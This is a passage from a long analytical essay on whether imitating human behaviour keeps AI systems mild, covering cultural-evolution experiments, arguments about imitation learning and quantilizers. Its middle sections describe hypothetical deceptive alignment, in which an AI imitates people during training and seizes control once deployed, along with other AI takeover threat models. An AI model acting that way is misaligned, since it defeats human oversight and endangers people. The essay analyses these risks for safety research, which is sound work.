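On the last attempt, average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum was about 154. Scores on the prediction test barely changed, from 4.6 to 4.5 out of ten.

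In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Speeds rose at about the same rate. Only six of the 56 students who received a theory got one that covered both factors. Those whose theory covered one factor mostly built wheels to match it, and they came away understanding that factor better and the other one worse. This somewhat supports the second premise, since a copied idea narrowed what people tried, although it didn't make their wheels slower.

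Olivier Morin told Scientific American that people's understanding of technology is imperfect but not nonexistent. The students had avoided changes that would have reduced both acceleration and speed. According to *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, another study with the same set-up found that understanding did help people improve. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* objects that such experiments probably reveal more about educated Westerners than about early hunters, who made their own bows and poisoned arrows. These are good reasons not to treat the wheel as a model of all technology. But the argument here only requires that a chain of people can get better results without understanding more, as these chains did.

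A model in Montrey and Shultz (2020), in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, helps to show how this works. Imagine toolmakers who are trying to find the ideal length for a spear, on a scale from 0 (the shortest plausible) to 1 (the longest). Their first guess is wrong by f, each trial costs c, and they give the first guess as much weight as v trials. The best number of trials is then

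n = √(fv/c) − v,

and the error that remains is √(cfv). Suppose that c is 0.01, v is 4 and the first guess is wrong by 0.4. If each later generation copies the previous result exactly and then experiments on the same terms, the formulas give:

| Generation | Error at the start | Average number of trials | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 8.6 | 0.13 |
| Second | 0.13 | 3.1 | 0.07 |
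| Third | 0.07 | 1.3 | 0.05 |

The third generation barely experiments and still makes the best spears. Anyone who watched only that generation would conclude that toolmakers are mild optimizers. But the improvement depends on accurate copying. Montrey and Shultz find that knowledge does not accumulate when learners can only infer the ideal length from the uneven spears they see.

#### Cassava

The best-known case from outside the laboratory is cassava, or manioc, a root that releases cyanide when people crush or chew it. The Tukanoans of the north-west Amazon prefer to grow the more toxic varieties, possibly because they yield more, according to *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day making the roots safe. The steps up to and including boiling remove most of the cyanide and the bitterness. The women then let the cassava sit for a few days,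 which removes a residue that could eventually cause goitre or nerve damage.

In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin discuss the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that Tukanoans could hardly have discovered the purpose of the last step from experience, because the method works and almost nobody gets ill. Henrich thinks people follow such customs because natural selection favoured those who trusted tradition over their own judgment.

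Mercier and Morin suspected that the bread tastes better after the wait. Darna Dufour, who did most of the research on Tukanoan cassava, told them that waiting gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer. Mercier and Morin accept that Tukanoans may have acquired this taste because of the custom, and they suggest checking this by having people from other cultures taste the bread. Under either explanation, the Tukanoans reached a low level of cyanide without aiming for it. If they waited because of the taste, then taste was a proxy reward that happened to favor what was good for their health.

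#### What this means for staying close to people

Copying therefore moves much of the optimizing from the individual to the population. An AI that perfectly imitated the fifth generation of wheel builders would make wheels that average about 95 percent of the maximum speed, with zero divergence from that generation as its base policy. The same AI would look like a strong optimizer if the first generation were the base policy. Staying close to people rules out plans that nobody has tried, but many of the remaining plans are very effective.

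People also tend to copy behavior that benefits the person doing it, even if it benefits no one else. A trader who studies profitable traders may learn to mislead the other side of a deal.

Nobody has measured how strong this selection is, but *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives a rough estimate. A brain that makes two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If one part in 10,000 of what it learns reaches later generations, culture advances around 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The estimate treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of natural selection, so it is little more than a guess.

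There are also strategies that people rarely find, whether or not they copy. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, paid people to choose ten moves through networks whose links were worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the most valuable links. The study had 15 populations, each with five generations of eight people, and only one of these 600 people discovered the strategy. A learning algorithm discovered it in less than five minutes, though it practised on 1,000 networks in that time and people practised on six.

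These people missed the strategy because they avoided routes with losses, not because they copied each other. The 120 people in the first generation had nobody to copy, and none of them found it either. When Brinkmann and colleagues included three machines in the first generation of 15 other populations, copying spread the machines' discovery, and in nine of those populations people in every later generation learned it. Most participants chose to learn from the highest scorer. Once people have learned from machines, a base policy that imitates people will include some of what the machines discovered, so the limit it places on an AI can shift.

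### Other explanations of human restraint

Fraud and blackmail are old methods that anyone could copy, yet most people don't use them. Something other than the rarity of new plans must be restraining people. If an AI copies what people do but lacks whatever restrains them, its own restraint may not survive a change of circumstances. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes a similar point about people, who can succeed with a technique they don't understand until the situation changes and they have to adapt it.

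A reader of Mercier and Morin's article gives another example, quoting the physician Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in 1981. Everyone in the area knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned. After a terrible harvest, the government paid record prices for processed cassava. Poor farmers sold all of theirs, came home hungry and ate the roots raw. They knew the rule but not what it protected them from, and under enough pressure they broke it. Training an imitator to earn a reward could put similar pressure on restraint it has only copied.

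#### Limited ability and resources

Perhaps people would pursue their goals harder if they could plan further ahead and had more time and money. If so, an imitator would copy people's modest plans, but also the wish for more that appears throughout what they write and do. Any training that made the imitator more capable would then remove the restraint. The human record would be of little help at that point. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* points out that a model's training data contain no examples of superintelligent AI, so the model would have to extrapolate.

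Limited ability must be part of what limits human ambition, but Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, rejects it as a full explanation. If it were the full explanation, the most intelligent and wealthy people would generally be the most ruthless, and they don't seem to be.

#### Institutions and rivals

Courts, employers, voters and competitors also limit how far people pursue their ambitions. If fear of them explains most restraint, people will behave worse when they expect to get away with it, and an accurate imitator will copy that pattern. A court can't imprison an AI, so the human behaviour most relevant to its situation might be that of people who expect no punishment.

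Byrnes doubts that institutions could do this on their own. Even good ones are vulnerable to capable, selfish people, and a good constitution does not quickly make a corrupt country well governed. Someone also has to keep the judges and police honest. According to Byrnes, institutions work because about 99 percent of people take pride in following norms and in punishing those who break them. That figure is Byrnes's impression, but institutions do seem to need some people who are willing to do this.

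#### A reward for approval

Byrnes attributes this pride to what he calls Approval Reward. He proposes that the human brain has an innate reward that responds when someone seems pleased while we and they are paying attention to each other. It also responds when we only imagine what that person would think, which in his view is why people follow norms when they are alone.

The theory also offers an answer to the puzzle about the cake. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor has never experienced the reward of being one, but the class feels worthwhile now because friends and role models would approve. Someone saving for a car feels proud of saving long before they can buy it. People become suspicious when a plan has no such immediate appeal. For example, when they hear that someone took a well-paid job to give the money away, they assume the person really wants the status.

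Byrnes and Schmied agree that social motives drive most long-term plans, but disagree about planning itself. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that people developed science, technology and industry by pursuing goals with the planning algorithms in their brains, since humanity had nobody to copy these things from. The wheel experiment supports part of each view. The chains produced faster wheels without anyone understanding more, but they did so because every student wanted a faster wheel and could see which ones were fast.

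The evidence for Approval Reward is thin. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes calls part of the theory speculative because scientists haven't yet identified some of the groups of neurons it relies on. A reader asked how approval could have led people to start punishing norm-breakers, when nobody would expect approval for it until it was already common. Byrnes suggested that people first got angry at anyone who made things worse for them, as when one sister wants pizza and the other argues for sushi. Others learned to read this anger as a sign of what the angry person values, and then showing anger could win approval. The reader found this explanation plausible, but it is still untested.

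In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes questions whether people genetically inherit any mechanisms for dealing with norms, and argues that these mechanisms come from cultural evolution. If Heyes is right, people learn some of their restraint from one another. This view is closer to the second premise than Byrnes's theory is.

If Byrnes is right, an AI that copied approved behaviour without having Approval Reward would be considerate in familiar situations, but nothing inside it would oppose a strong incentive to act otherwise. Byrnes observes that language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because they imitate people who have it. People disagree about whether this would last in much more capable models. Byrnes takes no side, because he expects the main danger to come from reinforcement learners that do not get their abilities from imitation.

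Approval doesn't limit ambition either. Byrnes notes that people become more ambitious when those around them admire ambition. One reader reported replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character they chose, and then feeling proud of selfish acts.

### An inventor, a conqueror and a crowd

*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* compares the spear-thrower with the bow. Both use leverage, but a bow also stores energy in bent wood. Making spear-throwers slightly longer or lighter would not have led anyone to this principle, so someone had to depart from common practice. Inventors are an exception to the premise that copying limits human ambition, even if they build mostly on what they have copied. The effect of anchoring an AI to a base policy therefore depends on whom that policy imitates. A base policy that imitates inventors gives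 unusual plans more probability than one that imitates everyone, so the same limit on divergence allows more of them.

Conquerors are a harder case because they copy ambition itself. Julius Caesar is said to have wept at how little he had achieved by the age at which Alexander the Great had conquered much of the known world. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes suggests that people also have an innate drive to feel feared, which is much stronger in some than in others. Whatever drives conquerors, rival armies have often stopped them. An AI that copied a conqueror's methods but had no equally strong rivals would lack that restraint.

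A crowd can also do harm when nobody in it is ambitious. Among the Onabasulu and their neighbours in Papua New Guinea, according to *Food taboos*, custom forbids women to eat fresh meat, juicy bananas and red forest fruits because people believe menstruation makes women sickly. *Food taboos* also notes that some groups use taboos to keep certain foods for themselves. In South Africa's Eastern Cape, *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* describes pregnancy taboos on fish, potatoes and peaches, although no research has linked these foods to the problems people fear. In Fiji, by contrast, pregnancy taboos target the most toxic sea animals and protect mothers and children. Someone who follows one of these customs will find it hard to tell whether it protects anyone.

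Neither source measures how much the useless taboos harm women's health, but losing good sources of protein is unlikely to help. An anchor would not protect anyone from such a custom. If 99 people in 100 follow it, an AI that always follows it diverges from them by only 0.01 nats, while an AI that never does diverges by 4.6 nats.

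## Whether a faithful imitator of people could be dangerous

An AI that only imitates has no reward to pursue, and a perfect imitator has zero divergence from the people it copies. If even a perfect imitator could cause a catastrophe, keeping an agent's behaviour close to human behaviour would offer little protection.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a faithful imitator of people very likely could not be dangerous. Michael Cohen also led the 2024 work on anchored language models, and Marcus Hutter works at Google DeepMind. Their main argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a poor imitation of a human on both counts, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitator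 will probably imitate people well, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how training could produce such a poor imitation.

Under a post about Cohen and Hutter's paper, one reader accepted the conclusion but not the reasoning. This reader wrote that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so we can't infer from history what people would do if they could. Another reader replied that most people wouldn't try. This second reader thought someone given $10 million would probably invest it safely rather than take risks to turn it into $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would be just as cautious. The first reader would be surprised if fewer than 10 percent of people wanted $10 trillion even without the broad consent of others, if they could get it and spend it.

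This objection weakens the claim about control but not the claim about extinction, which depends on what people want. The claim about control still partly holds, because an imitator with human abilities in a human position is no more able to take over the world than the people it copies. If it has abilities that no person has had, its behaviour is an extrapolation from human behaviour. The argument covers only extinction, and a faithful imitator of a fraudster would still commit fraud.

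### Planning without a limit

Learning algorithms tend to favour simple explanations of their data. David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries that the simplest explanation of human planning may leave out its limits. A good imitator of human decisions has to learn something like the planning that produces them, but it probably won't learn exactly the right version. People might plan only so far ahead, for example, while the imitator learns to plan with no time limit. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument in four steps:

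1. "Achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would".
2. An imitator will probably find that "achieve X optimally" is the simplest description of some human actions in its data.
3. In similar situations, it will then pursue X optimally instead of as a human would.
4. The optimal way to achieve X usually involves taking control of humanity and using all available resources for X.

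Cohen and Hutter reject steps 2 and 3. They argue that no human action looks like the work of a planner who would take over the world to make sure of success. Even someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from such a planner. And even if a few human actions happened to be optimal, the imitator has to explain all of its data, and a theory that people plan without limit in a few situations but act normally in the rest is more complicated than a theory that they always act normally.

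Evidence can quickly outweigh simplicity. Suppose an imitator starts out treating a limitless planner as a million times more likely than a limited one, because the limitless rule is 20 bits shorter. It then observes a trader going home at six with profitable work left to do. If a limited planner would do this half the time and a limitless one only one time in a hundred, each such evening multiplies the odds in favour of the limited planner by 50, so four evenings are enough to overturn the million-to-one lead.

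Cohen had made a similar point to Krueger in the discussion of an earlier post, *Just Imitate Humans?*. Krueger called it a very good argument but wasn't sure how decisive it was. Krueger suggested that a neural network may learn in a series of "aha" moments. It might first learn that people plan and only later learn the limits and shortcuts in their planning, and in the meantime it would be a dangerous planner.

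That period is less alarming if the network is still in training, because the training algorithm only compares the network's outputs with recorded human actions, and nobody acts on those outputs. A harder problem is that some choices rarely appear in the data. The trader who goes home at six reveals a limit because staying was possible. But hardly anyone has had the chance to seize a government or make a million copies of themselves, so the data contain few examples of people turning such chances down. An imitator would have to infer what people would do from how they behave with less power. It might well infer correctly, but the simple argument doesn't guarantee that.

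Krueger was also very uncertain how much the problem matters. Small mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless, and designers could choose a type of model that can't plan. But people do plan, so a model that can't would imitate them badly.

### Imitating only until training ends

An imitator might also copy people during training because it has a reason to, and stop afterwards. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019 and called it deceptive alignment. Their examples involve reinforcement learning, so Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument to imitators:

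1. A neural network could fit its training data by simulating a person and reporting what the person would do.
2. It could fit the data equally well by containing an agent with goals of its own. This agent knows that it is part of a program on a computer, that training changes the program to make its predictions more accurate, and that its outputs will later affect the world.
3. The agent would predict people accurately during training, to prevent training from changing its goals.
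4. Once the system was in use, the agent would stop imitating people and take control to pursue its goals.

Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that something like this might happen. Cohen and Hutter think it unlikely for an imitator, partly because the agent would have no use for the beliefs in step 2. Training favours such an agent only if it makes predictions more accurate. The agent needs to understand people and the calculation it is part of to do that, but it doesn't need to believe that it will still exist after the next training step or that its outputs will one day change the world.

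They also doubt that the agent could protect itself. Some part of the network must work out what a person would do, or the predictions would be wrong. During training, the agent only has to let that answer through, and "a rock could do that". Training would tend to replace the agent with a fixed connection, or to put its parameters (the numbers that determine what the network does) to better use. The agent could hardly prevent this through its choice of outputs, because it has to approve the answer every time and so has no way to steer the changes that training makes to a large number of parameters.

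Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to decay even if it shares its parameters with the part that predicts people. They compare it to a network that has learned to name the subjects of pictures and the artists of audio recordings. If training continues with pictures alone, the network gets worse at naming artists.

The point about beliefs is weaker for language models, which learn from text that includes many descriptions of how developers train and use AI. A model can know these facts without using them to choose its outputs, and pure prediction gives it no incentive to use them that way. But it could do so if later training provided the incentive. The point about decay depends on the design of the network. If the agent has almost no effect on the predictions, training has little reason to change it, and a large network may have spare capacity. Cohen and Hutter say that this argument is not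 conclusive and that some designs complicate it.

Still, they make a good case that a deceptive agent would not make an imitator more accurate, so it is hard to see why training would produce one. Deception is easier to explain under reinforcement learning, because an agent that understands how its outputs affect the world can earn more reward.

### Four other arguments

To predict well, an imitator must decide what to think about next. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Applied to an imitator, the argument is that its "attention director" has the goal of accurate prediction and will seek control over humanity because such control helps with most goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that the attention director has only ever affected a calculation that ends when the prediction is complete, so the simplest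 theory that fits its experience is that its choices affect nothing else. Their reply is convincing for a system that learns from a fixed set of data, but less so if operators keep training the imitator on a world that its own actions have changed.

Christiano's "Cartesian demon" argument, from 2016, is the strangest of the six. A good predictor considers many theories about where its data come from. In one of them, intelligent beings in another universe produce the data and will insert a "mistake" that serves their interests at a crucial moment. If the predictor takes this theory seriously, it will make the mistake. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to pick our world out of some range of possible worlds, and that a theory that picks our world from the same range without the beings is simpler and fits the data just as well. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior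 argument*, by a former sceptic, finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument as applied to an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power. But it concludes that the problem probably doesn't arise in practice, because the beings would need a simple universe, a great deal of computing power and a strong wish to influence other worlds. Christiano himself says only that the argument may be correct for the AI that people will actually build.

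The "character destiny" argument comes from a short story that Gwern Branwen published in 2022. In the story, an imitator of human text starts treating its recent output as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI. It continues the text as it predicts a writer would, and in such stories the AI takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that this is unlikely unless someone gives the imitator the beginning of such a story. Even then, they argue, it would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows a plan that would work. The reply holds for taking over the world but not for smaller crimes, since many authors could write a convincing blackmail letter.

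In 2023 Yudkowsky pointed out that a system able to simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must have that ability within it. According to the "rational subroutine" argument, this part of the system will also discover that control over people is the best way to reach its goals. But a planning routine only produces a plan. An imitator can work out which emails a person would send to get computers manufactured without sending them. The routine also plans the way people do, which Cohen and Hutter describe as a bit lazy. They are right that nothing inside the imitator has to carry out the plan. However, its operators might give it an email account and tell it to go ahead, and the plan would then be about as dangerous as one from the person it imitates.

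### What pure imitation gives up

In *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Christiano discusses a "copycat", a system that imitates its own user. Predicting what the user would do is a very roundabout way to solve the user's problems. To choose a route through a city, the copycat has to work out which route the user would take, including any wrong turns, even though the user only wants to get there. Christiano doesn't consider this a serious objection, because the copycat can use other methods as tools, such as a planning algorithm that might help it predict the user's plan.

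An imitator also inherits people's lack of skill. People are bad at steering robots by hand, for instance, and software already does it better. Christiano suggests imitating a person who has help from an AI. One AI performs basic movements, a person uses it to carry out a complicated task, and another AI learns to imitate the two together. If developers repeated this, each new AI could help people produce training data for the next, and the imitators might become much more capable than unaided people. But people's past behavior would then be weaker evidence of what the imitators will do, because the imitators would be copying people and machines working together.

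Christiano sees a serious problem when an imitator can't do what the person does. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds 95 percent of the time and knocks them over the other 5 percent. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but can knock them over just like the person does. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

KL divergence gives the same result. A robot that always knocks the blocks over has a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. A robot that ever stacks them slowly has an infinite divergence, because the person never does that. Yet everyone wants the robot to stack them slowly. A language model could fail in a similar way. If it can't prove a theorem, its closest imitation of a mathematician may be to write something that looks like a proof.

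Christiano concludes that a copycat may do things its user wouldn't do, and that people shouldn't even want a guarantee against this. Christiano also acknowledges that the obvious remedy, training the robot to maximize people's ratings of how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour, brings back the problems of maximization. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen replied that a good predictor will learn as much as it can of what a person does, and that wanting it to simply solve the task instead amounts to wishing for safe advanced AI. This is a fair defence of imitation as a safe option, but it means accepting that the robot may be useless.

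### Many fast copies

*Just Imitate Humans?* proposes to make up for the limits of imitators with speed and numbers. A group of people would live in a house with a computer, which would show them images, videos and other files, and they would type responses. A model would learn to imitate the group, and its makers would stop training it once they were satisfied. They could then run very many copies at much faster than human speed. A thousand copies at 100 times human speed, for example, would do 100,000 person-years of work in one year. Cohen asks whether this could be enough to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

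This removes some of the protection that the simple argument offers. Even if each copy behaved just as a person would, the copies together could have more power than any group of people has ever had. At that speed, each copy would go through a century of experience every year, and there are no data on how a person behaves after 300 years of experience. The copies would also share weaknesses, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool them all.

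One reader doubted that people, or imitations of them, would be safe in such unusual circumstances. The reader also expected accurate imitations to need more data and computing power than a dangerous AI would. A safe imitation has to get many details of human psychology right, because nobody knows which ones matter, while a dangerous AI can ignore most of them. Cohen replied that an AI couldn't take over the world without a good model of how people think strategically. Cohen also argued that small or moderate errors about human values wouldn't make an imitation indifferent to human life, and that operators could keep control by offering incentives, as employers do. That might be harder with workers who think 100 times faster than their managers.

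### Whether reinforcement learning would wear the mildness away

Cohen and Hutter want regulators to put stricter limits on AI that plans over the long term than on AI that imitates people. Current language models don't fit neatly into either group, since developers first train them to imitate people and then to earn rewards.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that an AI has only two practical ways to do something as difficult as running an innovative company for years. It can search for actions that lead to the results it wants (Byrnes calls this consequentialism), or it can copy skilled people. Byrnes thinks an AI that searches is ruthless by default, because it will use any action that works. If its designers try to teach it that lying is bad, it learns instead that getting caught lying is bad. An AI that copies people isn't ruthless by default, because most people aren't.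 Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation and that this is why they are mild, though he admits it isn't obvious that reinforcement learning plays only a small role.

Byrnes doesn't expect this to last. If language models continue to rely mainly on imitation, he thinks they will never get far beyond what people already know, and developers will eventually build a different kind of AI that does. If developers do get language models that far, he thinks it will be by making them search for results, and the models will become ruthless too. He considers a new kind of AI more likely.

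In the comments, Byrnes imagines putting millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To progress as humanity has since the Stone Age, the models would have to keep learning from their own ideas, and something would have to decide which ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate, so Byrnes concludes that they would have to keep what worked. Over the centuries, their behaviour would come increasingly from this selection rather than from people.

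One reader objected that people also discover things and pursue results, so a sufficiently good imitator should be able to do the same. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not how Joe changes during that month. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he predicted that a model whose training data contained no linear algebra could not learn the subject from textbooks well enough to extend it. Another reader suggested that the model could write notes to itself as it learned, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write useful ones. Byrnes answered that without changes to its parameters, the model could not understand its own notes any better than the textbooks. Neither he nor the reader had run the experiment. His claims were also about the models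 of early 2026. As models make more discoveries of their own, it matters more whether they have to become ruthless to do so.

Several readers thought AIs trained with reinforcement learning might not become ruthless. One pointed out that this training starts from a model that already imitates people, so it could produce an AI that pursues results but keeps human-like aims. The same reader still expected developers to make such systems ruthless by accident unless they were very skilled or very lucky. Another, more hopeful reader put the chance that a model would stay decent at over 50 percent if developers kept training its character throughout.

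Byrnes replied that this kind of character training depends on imitation. The training gets a model to write that it will be honest, and this works because people who write this usually are honest. If everyone who promised to be honest then lied, the same training would produce a liar. The further a model's parameters drift from what it learned from people, the less reason we have to expect character training to work.

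As Byrnes points out, developers could spend much more computing power on reinforcement learning than on imitation without wiping out the effects of imitation. The share they spend on reinforcement learning therefore isn't enough to tell whether those effects remain.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* gives a different reason for pessimism. Even if a model now behaves much like a decent person, it would not become superintelligent in the way a person would, so it could end up with different values. One reader replied that motivations reinforced throughout training will mostly persist, and that if a model turned on people once it had power, its good character would have been superficial from the start, because its training had rewarded it for sounding virtuous.

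Byrnes's own account of people is compatible with these replies. If a desire for approval keeps people from being ruthless, imitation might give an AI a working substitute for that desire. Nobody in these discussions has measured how much reinforcement learning the substitute could survive, but what the training rewards probably matters too. A model that earns more reward by deceiving the people who grade it learns to drop its scruples, which is much less likely if it is rewarded only for correct proofs.

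## Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a compromise between an imitator and a maximizer. It ranks the actions that people might take by expected proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by how often people would choose each. With q at 0.1, it picks from the top 10 percent of human behaviour.

MIRI presents quantilization as a precise form of "satisficing", or settling for an action that is good enough. An ordinary satisficer may accept any action above its threshold, however strange, while a quantilizer also weighs how likely people are to choose that action.

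### How a quantilizer chooses

The "best 10 percent" is a share of human probability, not of the number of actions. To turn a base policy β into a q-quantilizer:

1. Sort all actions by expected proxy reward, best first.
2. Go down the list, adding up the human probabilities β(a), until the total reaches q.
3. Give every action above that point the probability β(a)/q. The action at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over, and all actions below it get none.

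Suppose a trading agent has ten possible actions. The table shows the expected profit from each, how often people take it, and how often a 0.1-quantilizer would.

| Action | Profit ($1,000s) | People | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash the market with fake orders and bet on the fall | 5,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Exploit a price gap between two exchanges | 60 | 2% | 20% |
| Buy a neglected company after studying its accounts | 40 | 3% | 30% |
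| Buy a company whose sales are rising | 25 | 10% | 49.999% |
| Buy into a fashionable industry | 12 | 15% | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 8 | 25% | 0 |
| Do nothing | 5 | 19.9999% | 0 |
| Follow a newspaper tip | 2 | 12% | 0 |
| Sell in a panic | −10 | 8% | 0 |
| Bet heavily on a rumour | −30 | 5% | 0 |

Suppose also that a crash does $1 billion of damage to other people, which the proxy reward ignores, and that the other nine actions harm nobody. The averages per decision are then:

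| Agent | Profit | Damage | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | $7,600 | $1,000 | $6,600 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | $36,500 | $10,000 | $26,500 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | $60,500 | $100,000 | −$39,500 |
| Maximizer | $5 million | $1 billion | −$995 million |

The 0.1-quantilizer earns almost five times as much as people do and causes a crash once in 100,000 decisions. The best value of q here is about 0.05, with a balance of $28,000. Designers couldn't calculate the best q in practice, because they would need to know how much damage a crash does and how often people cause one. If they knew that, they could include the damage in the reward.

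### The guarantee and why nothing beats it

No action can become more than 1/q times likelier than it is among people. Let c(a) be any cost that the proxy reward leaves out, as long as it is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is then

Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (β(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × (expected cost of human behaviour).

The inequality holds because no cost is negative, so raising a probability to its limit can't reduce the total. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most ten times as much expected harm as people do, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. In the trading example, the expected harm equals these limits because the only harmful action is at the top of the list.

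This holds even if nobody knows the cost function. Conversely, only a limit on the density ratio can protect against every possible cost function. For example, if a policy makes some action 20 times more likely than it is among people, and that action is the only harmful one, the policy's expected cost is 20 times that of human behaviour.

Under such a limit, each action can have a probability of at most β(a)/q. A quantilizer earns the most reward possible because it gives the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Any policy that earns less gives some probability to a worse action while a better one is still below its maximum.

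The same limit applies to best-of-n with ten draws. An action can be chosen only if it is among them, and the chance of that is at most ten times its human probability. But in the trading example, best-of-10 earns $32,000 per decision, compared with $36,500 for the 0.1-quantilizer, because sometimes all ten draws are mediocre.

"Optimal" here means optimal for a problem in which designers know nothing about the hidden harms except that human behaviour causes few of them. A comment on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a 2023 post by Jeremy Gillen, points out that almost every reasonable way of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem. The best choice therefore depends on which of those problems resembles the real one. Designers who know that fake orders are the danger can do better by forbidding them.

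### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee compares the quantilizer with people, so it offers little protection if people often cause disasters. If traders crashed the market once in 10,000 decisions, their expected damage would be $100,000 per decision and the 0.1-quantilizer's would be $1 million. The proxy reward also has to be reasonably good, because picking a high-scoring action at random doesn't help if all of them are harmful.

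*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a quantilizer that has no human base policy. The quantilizer looks for situations with a high observed reward and picks one uniformly at random. Some observed rewards may be false, as in one example where a robot gets inflated rewards in the shower. If 1,000 situations have an observed reward of at least 0.9 and at most ten of those rewards are false, the average true reward is at least 0.891, even if the ten situations are worthless. But this analysis scores a worthless situation as zero, and a disaster would be much worse than that.

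#### The butterfly effect

A more basic worry is that ordinary actions might do more than a little harm. *Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* gives the example of a driver who stops at a yellow light instead of driving through. Stopping probably changes how long other people's journeys take, and so the timing of millions of future conceptions. In the next generation, different people will marry and have different children.

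Suppose that, through chains of events like this, half of all ordinary trades eventually do $1 billion of good and the other half do $1 billion of harm. People can't tell the good trades from the harmful ones, so the effects of human trading cancel out on average. But the guarantee limits expected harm without subtracting the good. By that measure, people cause $500 million of expected harm per trade, and a limit of ten times that amount is useless because it allows every trade in a quantilizer's top tenth to be harmful.

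This would happen only if the ranking favoured harmful trades. If the agent can foresee long-term effects no better than people can, it can't sort trades by them, and the good and bad effects should cancel out in the top tenth as well. The danger comes from an agent that can foresee these effects and has a proxy reward that rises with the harm. Such an agent might know which purchase will bankrupt a rival bank in five years, and rank it highly because the bankruptcy is profitable. MIRI also describes the problem in terms of expected effects. Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and also in repeated games.

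The worry is therefore more serious for very capable agents than for current ones. It also depends on how much small disturbances matter in the long run. *Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* notes that their effects sometimes offset each other and that some physical systems may be stable.

### Quantilizing as optimizing with few bits

A quantilizer with q = 2^−n gets about as much reward as a perfect optimizer limited to n bits of output, give or take a constant number of bits. For n = 10, q is about one in a thousand, and the optimizer can choose among about a thousand messages.

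The optimizer can match the quantilizer by using a long, fixed list of strategies drawn at random from the base policy, provided the people receiving its message can generate the same list. About one strategy in 2^n is good enough to be in the quantilizer's top fraction, so the first such strategy almost certainly appears within a few times 2^n places. The optimizer only has to send that strategy's position on the list, which takes a few more than n bits.

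The quantilizer can match the optimizer because the number of possible messages is limited. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) messages of at most n bits, so if the base policy makes them all equally likely, the best one has a probability above 2^−(n+1). A quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+1) must then choose that message or one that is equally good. If the base policy also includes longer messages but still gives the short ones a substantial share of its probability, q only has to be smaller by a constant factor.

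This second half assumes that a strategy with a short description is fairly likely under the base policy. This holds for a rich space of strategies, such as one where a short message can be a program that writes out the full plan. It doesn't hold in general for a base policy that imitates people, because a short program can describe a trade that no person would make. For such a policy, the equivalence holds only if the code reflects human behaviour, so that an action people take one time in 2^n has a description of about n bits. In such a code, the market crash in the trading example takes about 20 bits to describe.

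The equivalence between a quantilizer and an optimizer that can give only short answers covers only reward, so a reason to distrust the optimizer isn't necessarily a reason to distrust the quantilizer. The quantilizer's limit on harm depends on picking at random from its top fraction q, whereas the optimizer always sends the highest-scoring message it can. The equivalence is more useful as a warning about small values of q. Each halving of q adds another bit of choice, and people would choose a strategy that takes 40 bits to pick out about once in a trillion times.

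### When another strategy has a better guarantee

The cost functions so far were never negative, so the proxy reward could overrate an action but never underrate one. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops this assumption. Carey divides true utility into an explicit reward, which the agent can see, and an implicit reward, which it can't. Carey assumes that people's average implicit reward is at least −k, because a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will then show it in the demonstrations.

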